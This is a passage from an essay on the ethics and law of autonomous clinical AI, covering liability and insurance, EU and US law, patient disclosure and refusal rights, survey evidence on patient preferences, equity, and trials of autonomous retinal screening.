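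Insurance turns rare, unpredictable losses into a regular cost. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that a clinician sees at most 30,000 to 40,000 patients in a career, whereas one AI system could be used on hundreds of millions. At that scale, a company can expect some injuries every year and include their cost in its price. In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022) list liability protection among the costs that the per-patient charge has to cover. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reports that an autonomous retinal system already carried malpractice and liability insurance by 2019.

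The cost of compensating patients depends heavily on the task. If one blood thinner renewal in 10,000 causes an avoidable injury, and each injury costs $400,000 to compensate, the company needs $40 per renewal for compensation alone. Doctronic charged $4 at launch. If an antihistamine causes such an injury once in ten million renewals, the company needs only four cents. These rates are invented, but they show how an insurer's price could discourage a company from automating its most dangerous drugs. That price is an unreliable guide to danger, though, because insurers base their prices on claims rather than injuries. If only one in ten injured patients files a claim, $4 per renewal would cover the blood thinner claims, and the other nine patients would bear their own losses.

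Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about whether AI liability is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers also sell a small amount of cover expressly for AI losses. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of express cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But policies that don't mention AI can hide gaps in cover, as Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* warns, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from certain policies.

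Compensating patients would be hardest if a fault in a shared system injured many of them at once. If one bad update injured 200 patients, compensation at $400,000 each would total $80 million. A policy with a $20 million limit would cover a quarter of that, and a start-up might be unable to pay the rest. Regulators should therefore require a minimum amount of insurance that rises with the number of patients and the danger of the drugs.

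The company's promise covers harm only when clinics use the device properly and for its approved purpose, according to the summary of Abramoff's position in *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues, 2023). Clinics remain responsible for use and maintenance. A clinic is at fault if a retinal system correctly finds disease and nobody books the referral, or if staff use the system on a patient whom its approval excludes. *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* adds that professionals are liable if they use a tool despite serious professional doubts about the evidence for it.

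Sometimes the clinic and the AI both contribute to a failure, as when a clinic's dirty lens produces a blurred photograph and the AI reads it instead of rejecting it. Contracts can further complicate who is responsible. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to reimburse them for harm its own staff caused.

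Patients should not have to work out whether to sue the physician, the manufacturer or the hospital. One proposal in the review by Cestonaro and colleagues would treat all three as a single enterprise, jointly liable without proof of fault. The patient could then recover the full amount, and the defendants would divide the cost among themselves. This protects patients well, but it could make the supervising physician a defendant again. It would be fairer to limit joint liability to the manufacturer and the hospital, because both can insure against the risk and change how the service works.

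### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, while product liability and malpractice law determine who pays for it.

| | EU AI Act | EU product liability law | US malpractice and product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Must design for human oversight, explain the system's limits and monitor it after sale | Pays for injuries caused by a defect, even without fault | May pay for negligence or a defective product, though the status of software is unsettled |
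| Hospital or clinic | Must follow the instructions, monitor use and assign competent overseers | Usually owes nothing, unless it substantially modifies the product | Pays for its employees' malpractice, and perhaps for choosing an AI carelessly |
| Overseeing clinician | Carries out the oversight that the hospital assigns | Owes nothing as a user | Pays for care below the professional standard |

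The AI Act would give reviewers some protection. It requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that gave a doctor 30 seconds per case and penalised overrides would struggle to show that it had done this. But these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest, and the Act does not itself compensate injured patients. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) notes that the European Commission has withdrawn a separate directive, proposed in 2022, that would have made claims against AI developers easier to prove.

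The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does more for patients. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The woman with the blood thinner would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence such as the AI's records. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect or causal link that she had shown to be likely. The company would also be liable for a defect that its later update introduced.

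But an AI that makes an error is legally defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the AI misses one serious warning in 10,000 and doctors miss five, a court might decide that the AI is safe enough. The woman would then receive nothing under the directive, even though the AI's mistake caused her injury. A compensation fund that did not require proof of a defect would close this gap. Some articles that Cestonaro and colleagues reviewed suggest copying the US programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

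US malpractice cases depend on whether a physician fell below the standard of care. Saenz and colleagues describe an analysis of eight scenarios in which a physician follows or rejects an AI's advice. The physician risks liability in only two, by rejecting correct advice that matches standard care or by following wrong advice that departs from it. Mock jurors often excused the physician even in the second situation. But in all eight scenarios, a physician considers the advice. In a renewal without prior review, the patient would have to challenge the protocol, the hospital's choice of system or the company. The Milbank Memorial Fund notes that a hospital's duty to check its doctors' credentials could extend to assessing AI systems.

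Product liability in the United States has been a weak alternative. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor generally need not warn the patient. That defence makes little sense when no doctor stands between the software and the patient. *Behind the mask* (2023) reports that US courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare AI software.

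Decided cases offer little guidance on autonomous clinical AI. The closest disputes concern consumer chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but did not decide whether the company was liable. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* discusses a similar claim, Raine v. OpenAI. These cases may show how courts will treat software that deals directly with the public, but a licensed prescribing service has duties that a general chatbot does not.

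### Gaps worth accepting

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He defines a tragic choice as one in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Even after a well-reasoned choice, the doctor may feel guilty for years or face blame from the other patient's family.

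People can cope with a tragic choice by denying that it is tragic, by making it themselves and living with the distress, or by delegating it. Delegating it to another person only moves the burden to them, but a machine can make the choice without suffering. Danaher thinks we get this benefit only if we also stop looking for a human to hold responsible for the result. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing values into account.

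The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for it. If hospital managers let software divide a budget, they still chose that way of dividing it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice and making it are separate decisions, so one can be blameless when the other is not, much as two parties can reasonably leave a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. This is persuasive for bedside staff, but less so for whoever tells the software how much weight to give a patient's age, since they have made the tragic choice in advance for everyone.

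Most autonomous clinical decisions are not tragic in this sense. The AI should have sent the woman with black stools to a doctor, and it had no competing obligation. Danaher's argument fits the allocation of scarce intensive-care beds much better than prescription renewal or retinal screening. It also does not excuse leaving injured patients without help, and he suggests compensating them from social insurance funds.

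### An explanation and an apology

Compensation can pay for the woman's care, and an investigation can prevent the same error from injuring someone else. She may still want to know why it happened to her, and to hear somebody say sorry. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a patient who depends on an algorithm has nobody to entrust with their vulnerability. They make this point against delegating care to AI, but it also applies after a harm, when the patient may receive only a letter and a payment.

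A physician who set an AI's protocol can apologise for their part in an injury without admitting carelessness. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. We would expect him to feel something different from a bystander's regret, and would think badly of him if he did not. The physician's apology can express a similar feeling, but a message generated by the AI could not, because the AI has nothing to regret.

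The person who explains the harm needs access to the AI's records, enough medical knowledge to interpret them and permission to speak openly. That person should not also have to pay compensation, because that would give them a reason to say little. Many US states prevent patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of fault, and similar protection could cover these explanations.

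Having a physician answer for injuries takes much less time than having one review every decision in advance. If a service handles a million renewals a year and seriously injures 50 people, a physician could spend two days on each injury, or 100 working days. Reviewing every renewal for two minutes would take more than 4,000 working days. Wanting a human to answer for harm is therefore a strong reason to appoint one, but a weak reason to have a clinician approve every decision.

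Autonomous retinal screening meets these standards if the company insures against wrong results and the clinic takes responsibility for photographs and referrals. Prescription renewal without prior review meets them only for drugs whose risks the company can afford to insure, and only if a named person will explain any serious harm. Unsupervised dosing in septic shock does not meet them, because nobody knows its risks well enough to price insurance for them, and bedside staff would probably be blamed for doses they had no time to stop.

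## What patients may know, choose and refuse

Patients normally have a say in their care through informed consent, which means they understand the options and their risks before agreeing to one. Holding someone responsible for an injury afterwards does not give them that say. Consent could also be a condition on AI autonomy, but patients might claim any of three rights: to be told that no clinician reviewed a decision, to refuse the AI and see a human, or to choose the AI without a clinician.

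A health service can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. It can tell patients in one sentence on a screen that no clinician will check their case. If it lets patients refuse AI, it needs a clinician with time to see them. It can let them choose AI alone only if the system is safe enough.

### Being told

Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI. A patient could read that notice and still assume a doctor checks each renewal, especially since the prescription carries a physician's name. The ethical debate is mostly about whether patients should know that AI is involved, and less about whether they should know that nobody reviewed its decision.

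In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that clinicians have no general duty to tell patients when they use AI. He considers only systems that support a clinician's decision, and examines four arguments that using one without telling the patient is wrong.

One argument for telling patients about AI is that it may perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of patients or be biased against some ethnic groups, so patients should know the risk. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix or withhold an unsafe system rather than warn patients and use it anyway. He also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.

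One argument for telling patients about AI is that they can't refuse it if they don't know about it. Hatherley replies that patients have no right to refuse every use of AI by their doctor, because such a right would be far too broad.

**Materiality.** Doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI meets this standard because many patients would change their minds if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that patients' reactions alone cannot determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He also uses the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's comparison of an AI's advice to other influences on a doctor's judgement, such as a half-remembered lecture or the last 30 patients.

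**Self-determination.** An AI may favour different outcomes from those the patient would, or give advice that the doctor cannot explain. Hatherley replies that a doctor who knows which outcomes the system favours can still discuss the options with the patient, and that telling the patient about an opaque system does not make it any easier to understand.

Hatherley also wrote that there was no evidence of patients avoiding doctors who use AI, but there is now some. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 US adults trusted a fictional physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, when the description mentioned AI assistance. This weakens that reply but doesn't affect his point about homophobia.

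Much of Hatherley's argument fails when the AI replaces the clinician. If an AI renews a prescription by itself, no doctor weighs its output alongside other influences, and nobody is there to notice if it favours the wrong outcome for the patient. Hatherley also distinguishes a right to refuse any involvement of AI from a right to refuse care by AI alone, and he argues only against the first.

Telling patients that no doctor will read their request is also a safeguard, whatever they prefer. Suppose a man who takes blood-pressure tablets has fainted twice. He may expect a doctor who reads his request to ask about anything important, so he has more reason to mention the fainting or ask for a human if he knows that no doctor will read it.

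Hatherley's most useful warning, that hospitals and companies may use disclosure to excuse using badly designed systems, still applies to autonomous AI. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that consent cannot make up for missing evidence that an AI is safe, effective and fair. They add that consent forms have grown so long that patients rarely read them, and that patients often have to accept everything or go elsewhere. A notice for prescription renewals should therefore be short. It could tell patients that no doctor will review the request unless they ask, and list the records the AI cannot access.

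Under conditional autonomy, a clinic may not know in advance who will read a result. With AITIC's AI strategy for mammograms, for example, nobody could tell a woman beforehand whether a radiologist would look at her images. The invitation could describe this arrangement, and the results letter could state whether a person had looked at them.

### Refusing AI and seeing a human

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Part of their case concerns bias, opacity and the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they want. The most distinctive part is political:

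1. People may act on rational concerns about the future of their society.
2. A concern is rational if someone can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, in a way that fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people.
3. Some concerns about medical AI meet this standard, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis.

Patients may therefore refuse the use of AI in their care. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) describes this right as protecting the patient as a political actor. On this view, refusing AI is rather like joining a boycott, and patients need not show that the AI would harm them personally.

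Hatherley objects that rational concerns about a practice do not give patients a right to refuse it. Many people have had such concerns about managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, but patients have no right to refuse it on those grounds. He adds that hospitals would need duplicate equipment as AI becomes part of X-ray and MRI machines. His point about managed care is persuasive, but his point about equipment is weaker because Ploug and Holm want doctors to make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, and do not ask hospitals to remove AI from their machines.

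A patient can also refuse an autonomous service on simpler grounds, because people may refuse treatment for any reason. Redrup Hill and colleagues note that in the UK those reasons include distrust of AI, but that it is less clear whether patients can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a sample they have already given. The same uncertainty applies to retinal photographs.

Patients who refuse an autonomous AI service may have no care at all, whereas those who refuse an assistive tool still have a doctor. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish a patient's claim to keep AI out of their care from a claim that the hospital should provide a parallel human service. They think the second claim is harder to justify because a parallel service uses staff and money that other patients need. But they are writing about language models that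 clinicians supervise. When the AI acts alone, patients need some human service to be able to refuse it without losing care.

How much of doctors' time that service takes depends on how many people refuse the AI. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewals a day and a doctor needs ten minutes for each patient who refuses it. Doctors would need just over eight hours a day in total if 5% refuse, and about 67 hours if 40% do. These patients join the same queue as those the AI hands over for medical reasons, so doctors should see urgent cases first.

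Patients who refuse AI may also be worse off. In the earlier example of clear cases, insisting on a clinician would raise a patient's risk of an error from 1% to 4%. Adults may accept that risk, just as they may decline an effective drug, but someone has to tell them about it. A service may also fairly ask them to wait longer than other patients, within limits. A woman whose tablets run out on Friday has no real choice if the doctor isn't free until Tuesday, unless the service gives her a few days' supply.

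Ploug and Holm accept that refusal is a poor protection against mistakes. Patients who refuse lose the benefits of AI and do nothing to correct its errors, and as AI improves, more patients will give up the right to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which another AI could provide. The second AI would have to be independent, because the same software will usually give the same wrong answer to the same data. This right would cost little to honour, but it would not help a patient who wants to talk to a person.

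EU data protection law gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. But *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2024) finds no explicit equivalent for medical decisions in European patients' rights. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a proposed EU charter that would add one, along with a right to meaningful human contact.

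### Choosing AI alone

Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should have a right to a fully automated decision if it is likely to produce a better outcome than one involving a human. Health services exist to provide the best care they can, so it would be wrong to withhold a more accurate diagnosis just because no doctor could reconstruct the reasoning behind it. A hospital would then have to justify adding a clinician's review rather than justify leaving it out.

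This right would apply to few services today, because hardly any trials have compared AI alone with AI plus a reviewer in real patients. But people may also want AI alone because it is quicker, cheaper or more private. It seems reasonable to let an adult accept a small, known risk to get blood-pressure tablets tonight. This reasoning does not cover risks nobody has measured, since the patient would not know what they were accepting, or drugs such as antibiotics, whose misuse harms other people by breeding resistant bacteria.

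### Deciding what treatment is for

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, giving priority to those likely to extend life, but some patients would rather have less time and feel better. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that if designers fix such value judgements in advance and hide them, medicine risks returning to a time when doctors decided what was good for their patients. She wants "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals.

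Software can rank treatments using a value judgment that the patient was never asked about. Suppose one cancer treatment gives a patient 14 months of life, six of them severely ill, and another gives ten months, one of them severely ill. Let v be the value to the patient of a month of severe illness, where a good month counts as 1. The first treatment is worth 8 + 6v and the second 9 + v, so the first is better only if v is above 0.2. A system that ranks treatments by survival alone counts every month equally, which sets v at 1. A patient who would set v at 0.1 gets the wrong recommendation, even if the survival estimates are accurate.

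Detecting retinopathy is different, because whether a retina is damaged does not depend on what the patient wants. Designers still make a value judgement when they choose how readily the system should refer people. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked patients which kind of diagnostic error they would rather an AI made. Of those who answered, 46.5% preferred frequent false alarms to missed diagnoses, 36.3% preferred the reverse, and 17.2% wanted a balance. A screening programme can reasonably set one threshold after consulting patients, because a referral commits nobody to treatment, but it can't decide for everyone how much suffering a longer life is worth.

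This helps clarify the term "essentially human task", which Muyskens and colleagues use but barely define. A better definition is a task that requires someone to decide what treatment is meant to achieve for a particular patient. Including every task that involves values would be too broad, because a machine could then never read a retinal scan. Choosing between chemotherapy and comfort care fits the better definition, but measuring a spine does not. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription becomes an essentially human task if the patient is wondering whether a lower risk of stroke is worth feeling dizzy every morning.

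Even then, it is the patient who must decide. An AI could ask patients good questions about their goals and calculate which treatment fits the answers. This may serve them better than a doctor who assumes everybody wants to live as long as possible. The case for a clinician is strongest when patients do not yet know what they want. Someone who has just learned they are dying may need to talk with another person before they can answer a question about trade-offs.

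### Care that nobody can explain

Many AI systems combine so many features of a case that even their designers can't trace how they reached a result. Critics object that these opaque systems erode respectful care. Patients may find a frightening diagnosis easier to accept if they understand it, and may be more willing to keep taking an unpleasant drug if they know why they need it. A doctor who can only repeat the AI's answer can't give them these explanations. Critics make exceptions for doctors who can confirm the answer independently and for patients whose condition is so dire that they have little to lose.

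A patient's need for an explanation depends more on what they have to decide than on how desperate they are. Someone with healthy retinas only has to return for the next test, while someone considering chemotherapy has to weigh reasons. It is therefore odd to let opaque AI act without a doctor's confirmation only when patients are desperate. That rule would permit it for the dying and forbid it in retinal screening, where few people want to know why their result is normal.

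The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium helps people with unstable moods. Critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which patients took it in trials and how closely the current patient resembles them. Researchers can provide the same information about an AI that does one well-tested task, such as screening retinas, but the comparison with lithium is much weaker for an AI that devises a new combination of treatments for each patient, because no trial will have tested that combination.

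Ploug and Holm argue that explaining a diagnosis is also a moral act, because a doctor has to judge what the patient needs to know, how much they can take in and where they are vulnerable. When nobody can explain a decision in this way, Ploug and Holm would tell patients how the system uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs and which parts of the work people do. This information is enough to help a patient challenge a result, but it won't comfort someone who has just learned that they may go blind. A person should therefore deliver serious news.

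Patients say they value explanations. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 70.2% preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. However, the question did not specify how much accuracy they would give up, and some might have answered differently if their choice had meant missing one cancer in every ten.

### What patients say they want

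Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. They asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of 12,652 answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Together, with physicians making the final decision | 72.9% |
| Together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Together, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
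| AI alone | 4.4% |

About as many people wanted the AI to make the final decision as wanted no AI. The sample was not random, and 72% of the patients said they knew little or nothing about AI. Because the question assumed that the AI and doctors were equally accurate, the answers don't show what people would choose if the AI were more accurate. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025), a review, found that most patients preferred doctors who use AI, but that some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate.

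Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured this trade-off more directly. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI was diagnosing a rash from a photograph and to choose between pairs of visits. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with a clinician present. They were 32.5 points more likely to choose an AI that outperformed specialists than one that was worse than a general practitioner.

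Accuracy therefore seems to matter more than a clinician's involvement, but this depends on how accurate the AI is to begin with. An AI that matched a general practitioner gained 19.1 points, and improving from there to better than a specialist added another 13.4. If regulators would never let an AI worse than a general practitioner act alone, only the 13.4-point gain is relevant, and on average people valued the clinician more than that.

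Other studies also find that people strongly prefer human doctors. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), patients discussing surgery preferred a doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI with no doctor. Older research by Longoni and colleagues tested what people did as well as what they said. When offered a free stress diagnosis, 40% of people enrolled if a clinician would provide it and 26% if a computer would, although both were described as equally accurate.

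Preferences also vary with the task. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management* (2026), half the people with diabetes surveyed preferred AI for collecting and tracking their data, but participants favoured clinicians for treatment decisions and personal reflection. None of these studies covered renewing a drug the patient already takes, for which people may care less about seeing a doctor. If most patients prefer doctors, that is a good reason to keep one available, but not to stop other patients from choosing AI.

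### The patient who cannot be asked

A patient in septic shock may be unconscious or too confused to understand a question about AI. Doctors treat such patients on presumed consent, the assumption that most people would agree to urgent care if asked. Presumed consent therefore covers only treatment that most patients would probably accept.

Hospitals cannot yet presume that patients would accept AI that sets doses without a clinician's approval. Most patients want a physician to have the final say when accuracy is equal, and nobody has shown that unsupervised dosing is as good as a doctor's. Better evidence could change that presumption. Suppose a proven system cut deaths from 40 to 36 in every 100 patients. A hospital that still required a doctor to approve each dose would be assuming that patients would accept four extra deaths per 100 to keep that approval, and probably few would. Until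 such evidence exists, unsupervised dosing could be used only in research, under the strict rules that apply to studies of patients who cannot consent.

A hospital has less excuse for ignoring a patient's wishes about an AI that gives doses than about one that issues alerts. An alert only prompts staff to look at a patient, but a dose is treatment, and the hospital can stop an AI from treating one person without affecting anyone else. A hospital might still argue that its AI is part of the building, like the ventilation, and needs nobody's consent. Spector-Bagdady and London say something like this, but about sepsis alerts in electronic records, which neither patients nor clinicians can usually switch off. They argue that such alerts must meet rigorous standards of evidence and that asking for consent is no substitute.

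Some patients will have left advance directives. Most of these concern treatments and outcomes, for example by refusing dialysis or prolonged life support, and any dosing system would have to obey those limits. A directive might also refuse AI itself. Staff should honour that refusal while a doctor is at the bedside and can choose the doses at little extra cost. If AI later proves much safer, a patient could die because staff honoured the refusal, but adults may refuse life-saving treatment in advance if they understood what they were refusing. A directive that asks for AI alone carries less weight, because a patient cannot oblige a hospital to use an unproven system.

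If a patient has left no instructions, doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A daughter may know that her father would hate to survive in a nursing home, but she is unlikely to know what he thought about software that adjusts noradrenaline, and there is no time to ask her about every dose. Staff should therefore ask relatives about the aims and limits of treatment, and tell them if an AI is setting doses. If the daughter objects to the AI, the decision should depend on whether her father would have objected. When he recovers, staff should tell him that an AI set his doses.

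If AI autonomy requires patient consent, retinal screening meets that requirement when patients know that no specialist will routinely see a clear photograph and can ask for a specialist to look at it. An AI that renews prescriptions without prior review must also check that the patient still wants the drug, and give anyone who prefers a doctor enough tablets to last until one is available. In septic shock, presumed consent could cover a closed-loop system that keeps blood pressure at a clinician's target, if trials have shown the system to be safe in such patients, but not an unproven AI that chooses the treatment strategy.

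## Fair access and unequal risk

Patients can choose between an AI and a doctor only if they can reach a doctor. For those who can't, AI autonomy seems fairer. Requiring a clinician to review every result confines a service to places with enough clinicians, which are usually richer, so the requirement mostly protects people who already have good care.

Fairness is also an argument against autonomy. When software can do part of a doctor's work cheaply, a government or insurer has a reason to offer poorer patients the software alone. Those patients would then bear the risk of errors that nobody checks, while wealthier patients would still have doctors.

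Which argument is stronger depends on whether poorer patients would otherwise see a doctor or get no care.

Part of the access problem is time. Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now* cites survey data showing that American patients spend an average of two hours on a 20-minute visit to a doctor, and that people who are poor or unemployed spend up to 28% longer. An AI test during an existing appointment spares them a second trip. But doctors who treat poor patients in the United States argue in The Nation (2026) that enthusiasm for AI misses the main issues, as their patients' hospitals close and many lose Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who have no doctor for reasons like these lack care because of decisions that somebody could reverse.

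### Economy class

In an interview with the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2026), Robert Wachter predicted a basic level of care "akin to coach on an airplane". It would be safe, generally effective and perhaps convenient, but impersonal, with AI managing vaccinations and many chronic diseases. People who wanted a human would pay for one, through a more expensive insurance plan or out of pocket. For psychiatry, he imagined a choice between $300 an hour for a person and $20 a month for a chatbot.

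Wachter sees nothing "super wrong" with this if the people who pay more get more attention but no better results. He points out that Americans without good insurance often can't see a doctor now and end up in emergency rooms. He told Health Populi (2026) that medicine has already accepted a similar change, since nurse practitioners, who cost less and have less training than doctors, see patients where physicians are scarce. He also cited a study that found a primary-care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide recommended preventive care.

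The comparison with air travel implies that AI-only care would be fair only if it were as safe as the care that wealthier patients get, which is a higher standard than the comparison seems to set. Passengers in economy and first class are on the same plane, so they run the same risk of a crash, and first-class passengers pay extra for comfort.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler expect AI care to be safer than a doctor's. In their reply to Wachter, they write that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs unsuitable at their age. These figures show that doctors make many mistakes, but they don't show that AI makes fewer. If Emanuel and Baker-Butler are right about AI, patients who pay extra for a doctor's decision will get worse care.

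Wachter calls their argument too optimistic because it neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing patients and choosing treatments. Some of that work affects health, since a patient may get treatment only because someone phoned after a missed appointment or argued with an insurer. Wealthier patients could have both an accurate AI and a doctor who follows its advice and handles everything else. Poorer patients with only the AI might get equally accurate diagnoses but still end up in worse health.

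Banning AI-only care would not by itself give poorer patients a doctor. It could make care more equal only by leaving some people with less and nobody with more, which philosophers call levelling down. Sandle (2026) suggests in *AI and healthcare* that the central question may be whether AI makes good medical expertise available to more people, not which class of medicine it represents. But a cheap service can also weaken demand for a better one. Well-off patients are best placed to complain about the cheap service's faults, but they have little reason to do so if they never use it.

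### Trials of autonomous retinal screening

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The main trial behind the authorisation screened 900 patients in primary-care offices, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The AI detected 87.2% of those with disease, missing about one case in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could read the images of 96.1% of patients. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) adds that the trial judged the AI against a standard based on patients' outcomes and found no racial or ethnic bias.

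Wolf and colleagues tested whether an AI eye exam would get more people screened. They recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes and randomly assigned 81 to the AI exam during a clinic visit. The other 83 received a referral to an eye-care provider and education about why the exam mattered.

| Result within six months | AI exam in the clinic | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye exam | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
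| Saw an eye-care provider | 16 of the 25 with a positive AI result (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

The referral figures exclude one participant who had joined another screening study. The screening rates differ greatly because staff took the photographs on the spot. The follow-up rates are harder to compare because the 64% is for patients who had just heard that they had signs of disease, while the 22% is for patients sent for a routine check.

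A retina specialist later reviewed the AI's images. The accuracy figures from that review imply that about ten of the 25 positive results were correct and 15 were false alarms. None of the 18 people examined in the referral group had retinopathy. If the disease was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the referral group had it but were not diagnosed during the trial.

Screening rates did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity, income or education, and could not differ in the AI group because everyone in it had the exam. This matters because, of the participants who had never had an eye exam before the trial, 63% were Black and 83% had Medicaid, compared with 28% and 37% of the others. Much of that difference seemed to arise because those without a previous exam had developed diabetes more recently. Among participants with a positive AI result, the nine who missed their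 follow-up were also more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The AI may have closed a gap in testing while a similar gap opened in treatment.

The trial also doesn't show that AI autonomy produced the gain. Wolf and colleagues did not test having clinic staff take the same photographs and send them to a human reader elsewhere. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that comes closer to showing this. It randomly assigned 275 patients who needed a referral to get the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human to grade their photographs. Of those who got immediate results, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Speed therefore seems to help, although the difference was barely statistically significant and almost half of the patients with immediate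 results still didn't go.

### The Delphi study

Nichol and colleagues ran a Delphi study on how research ethics should apply to trials of autonomous AI, using retinal screening in young people as an example. In a Delphi study, experts answer surveys, see a summary of the group's answers and try to reach agreement. The 14 panel members were all based in the United States and had expertise in fields such as ophthalmology, AI, bioethics and patient advocacy. Twelve answered the first survey, ten answered the second, and 13 contributed to a final online meeting.

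A statement reached consensus if at least 80% of respondents agreed with it, so agreement from eight people was enough in the second survey. Nine statements reached consensus. After the meeting, the researchers drew up nine recommendations.

| Recommendation | What a trial should do |
|---|---|
| Be open about data | Describe how the training data compare with the patients in the trial |
| Assess bias before deployment | State how large a difference between groups would require action |
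| Test across clinical settings | Include the kinds of clinic that will use the AI |
| Address health inequities | Identify barriers to care and plan how to reduce them |
| Involve those affected | Record how patients, clinicians or communities shaped the design |
| Strengthen consent | Explain the AI's role and any further use of patients' data |
| Compare with existing care | Measure accuracy and outcomes that matter to patients |
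| Evaluate access to later care | Check whether patients can get the follow-up they need |
| Assess cost and access | Consider whether costs shift to patients or poorly funded services |

The panel split almost evenly on four statements. One was that evaluating clinical AI is not significantly different from evaluating any other treatment. Two others were reasons why it is different: results may not transfer to other places or populations, and they often depend more on whether patients can get further care. A trial should check for both problems whether or not they are new, so this disagreement has little practical effect. The fourth statement was that researchers should calculate an AI's cost-effectiveness separately for different populations. That does affect decisions, because a service can save money overall while costing rural patients more.

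The experts also disagreed about screening people who may not get treatment. One wrote that the AI "per se has zero social value" and that the value comes from more screening and fairer access to care. Another worried that this kind of reasoning could become an excuse not to screen people without insurance.

Agreement among 14 experts does not show that the recommendations work. Before the first survey, the experts read that earlier research had demonstrated the technology's safety, effectiveness and equity in children, which may have influenced their answers. Two of the researchers, Risa Wolf and Michael Abramoff, had also run the trial in young people, and Abramoff has a financial interest in the system.

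### What a detected case is worth

Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, welcomes the recommendations but warns that they may need to change for AI that treats or triages patients, or for countries that finance care differently. Sullivan argues that ethical evaluation should cover the complete care pathway. Researchers would compare the whole service with AI against the existing one, including how many people each reaches, how long they wait and whether they complete their referrals. They would also count other problems that a doctor might notice but the AI could miss, such as a swollen optic nerve.

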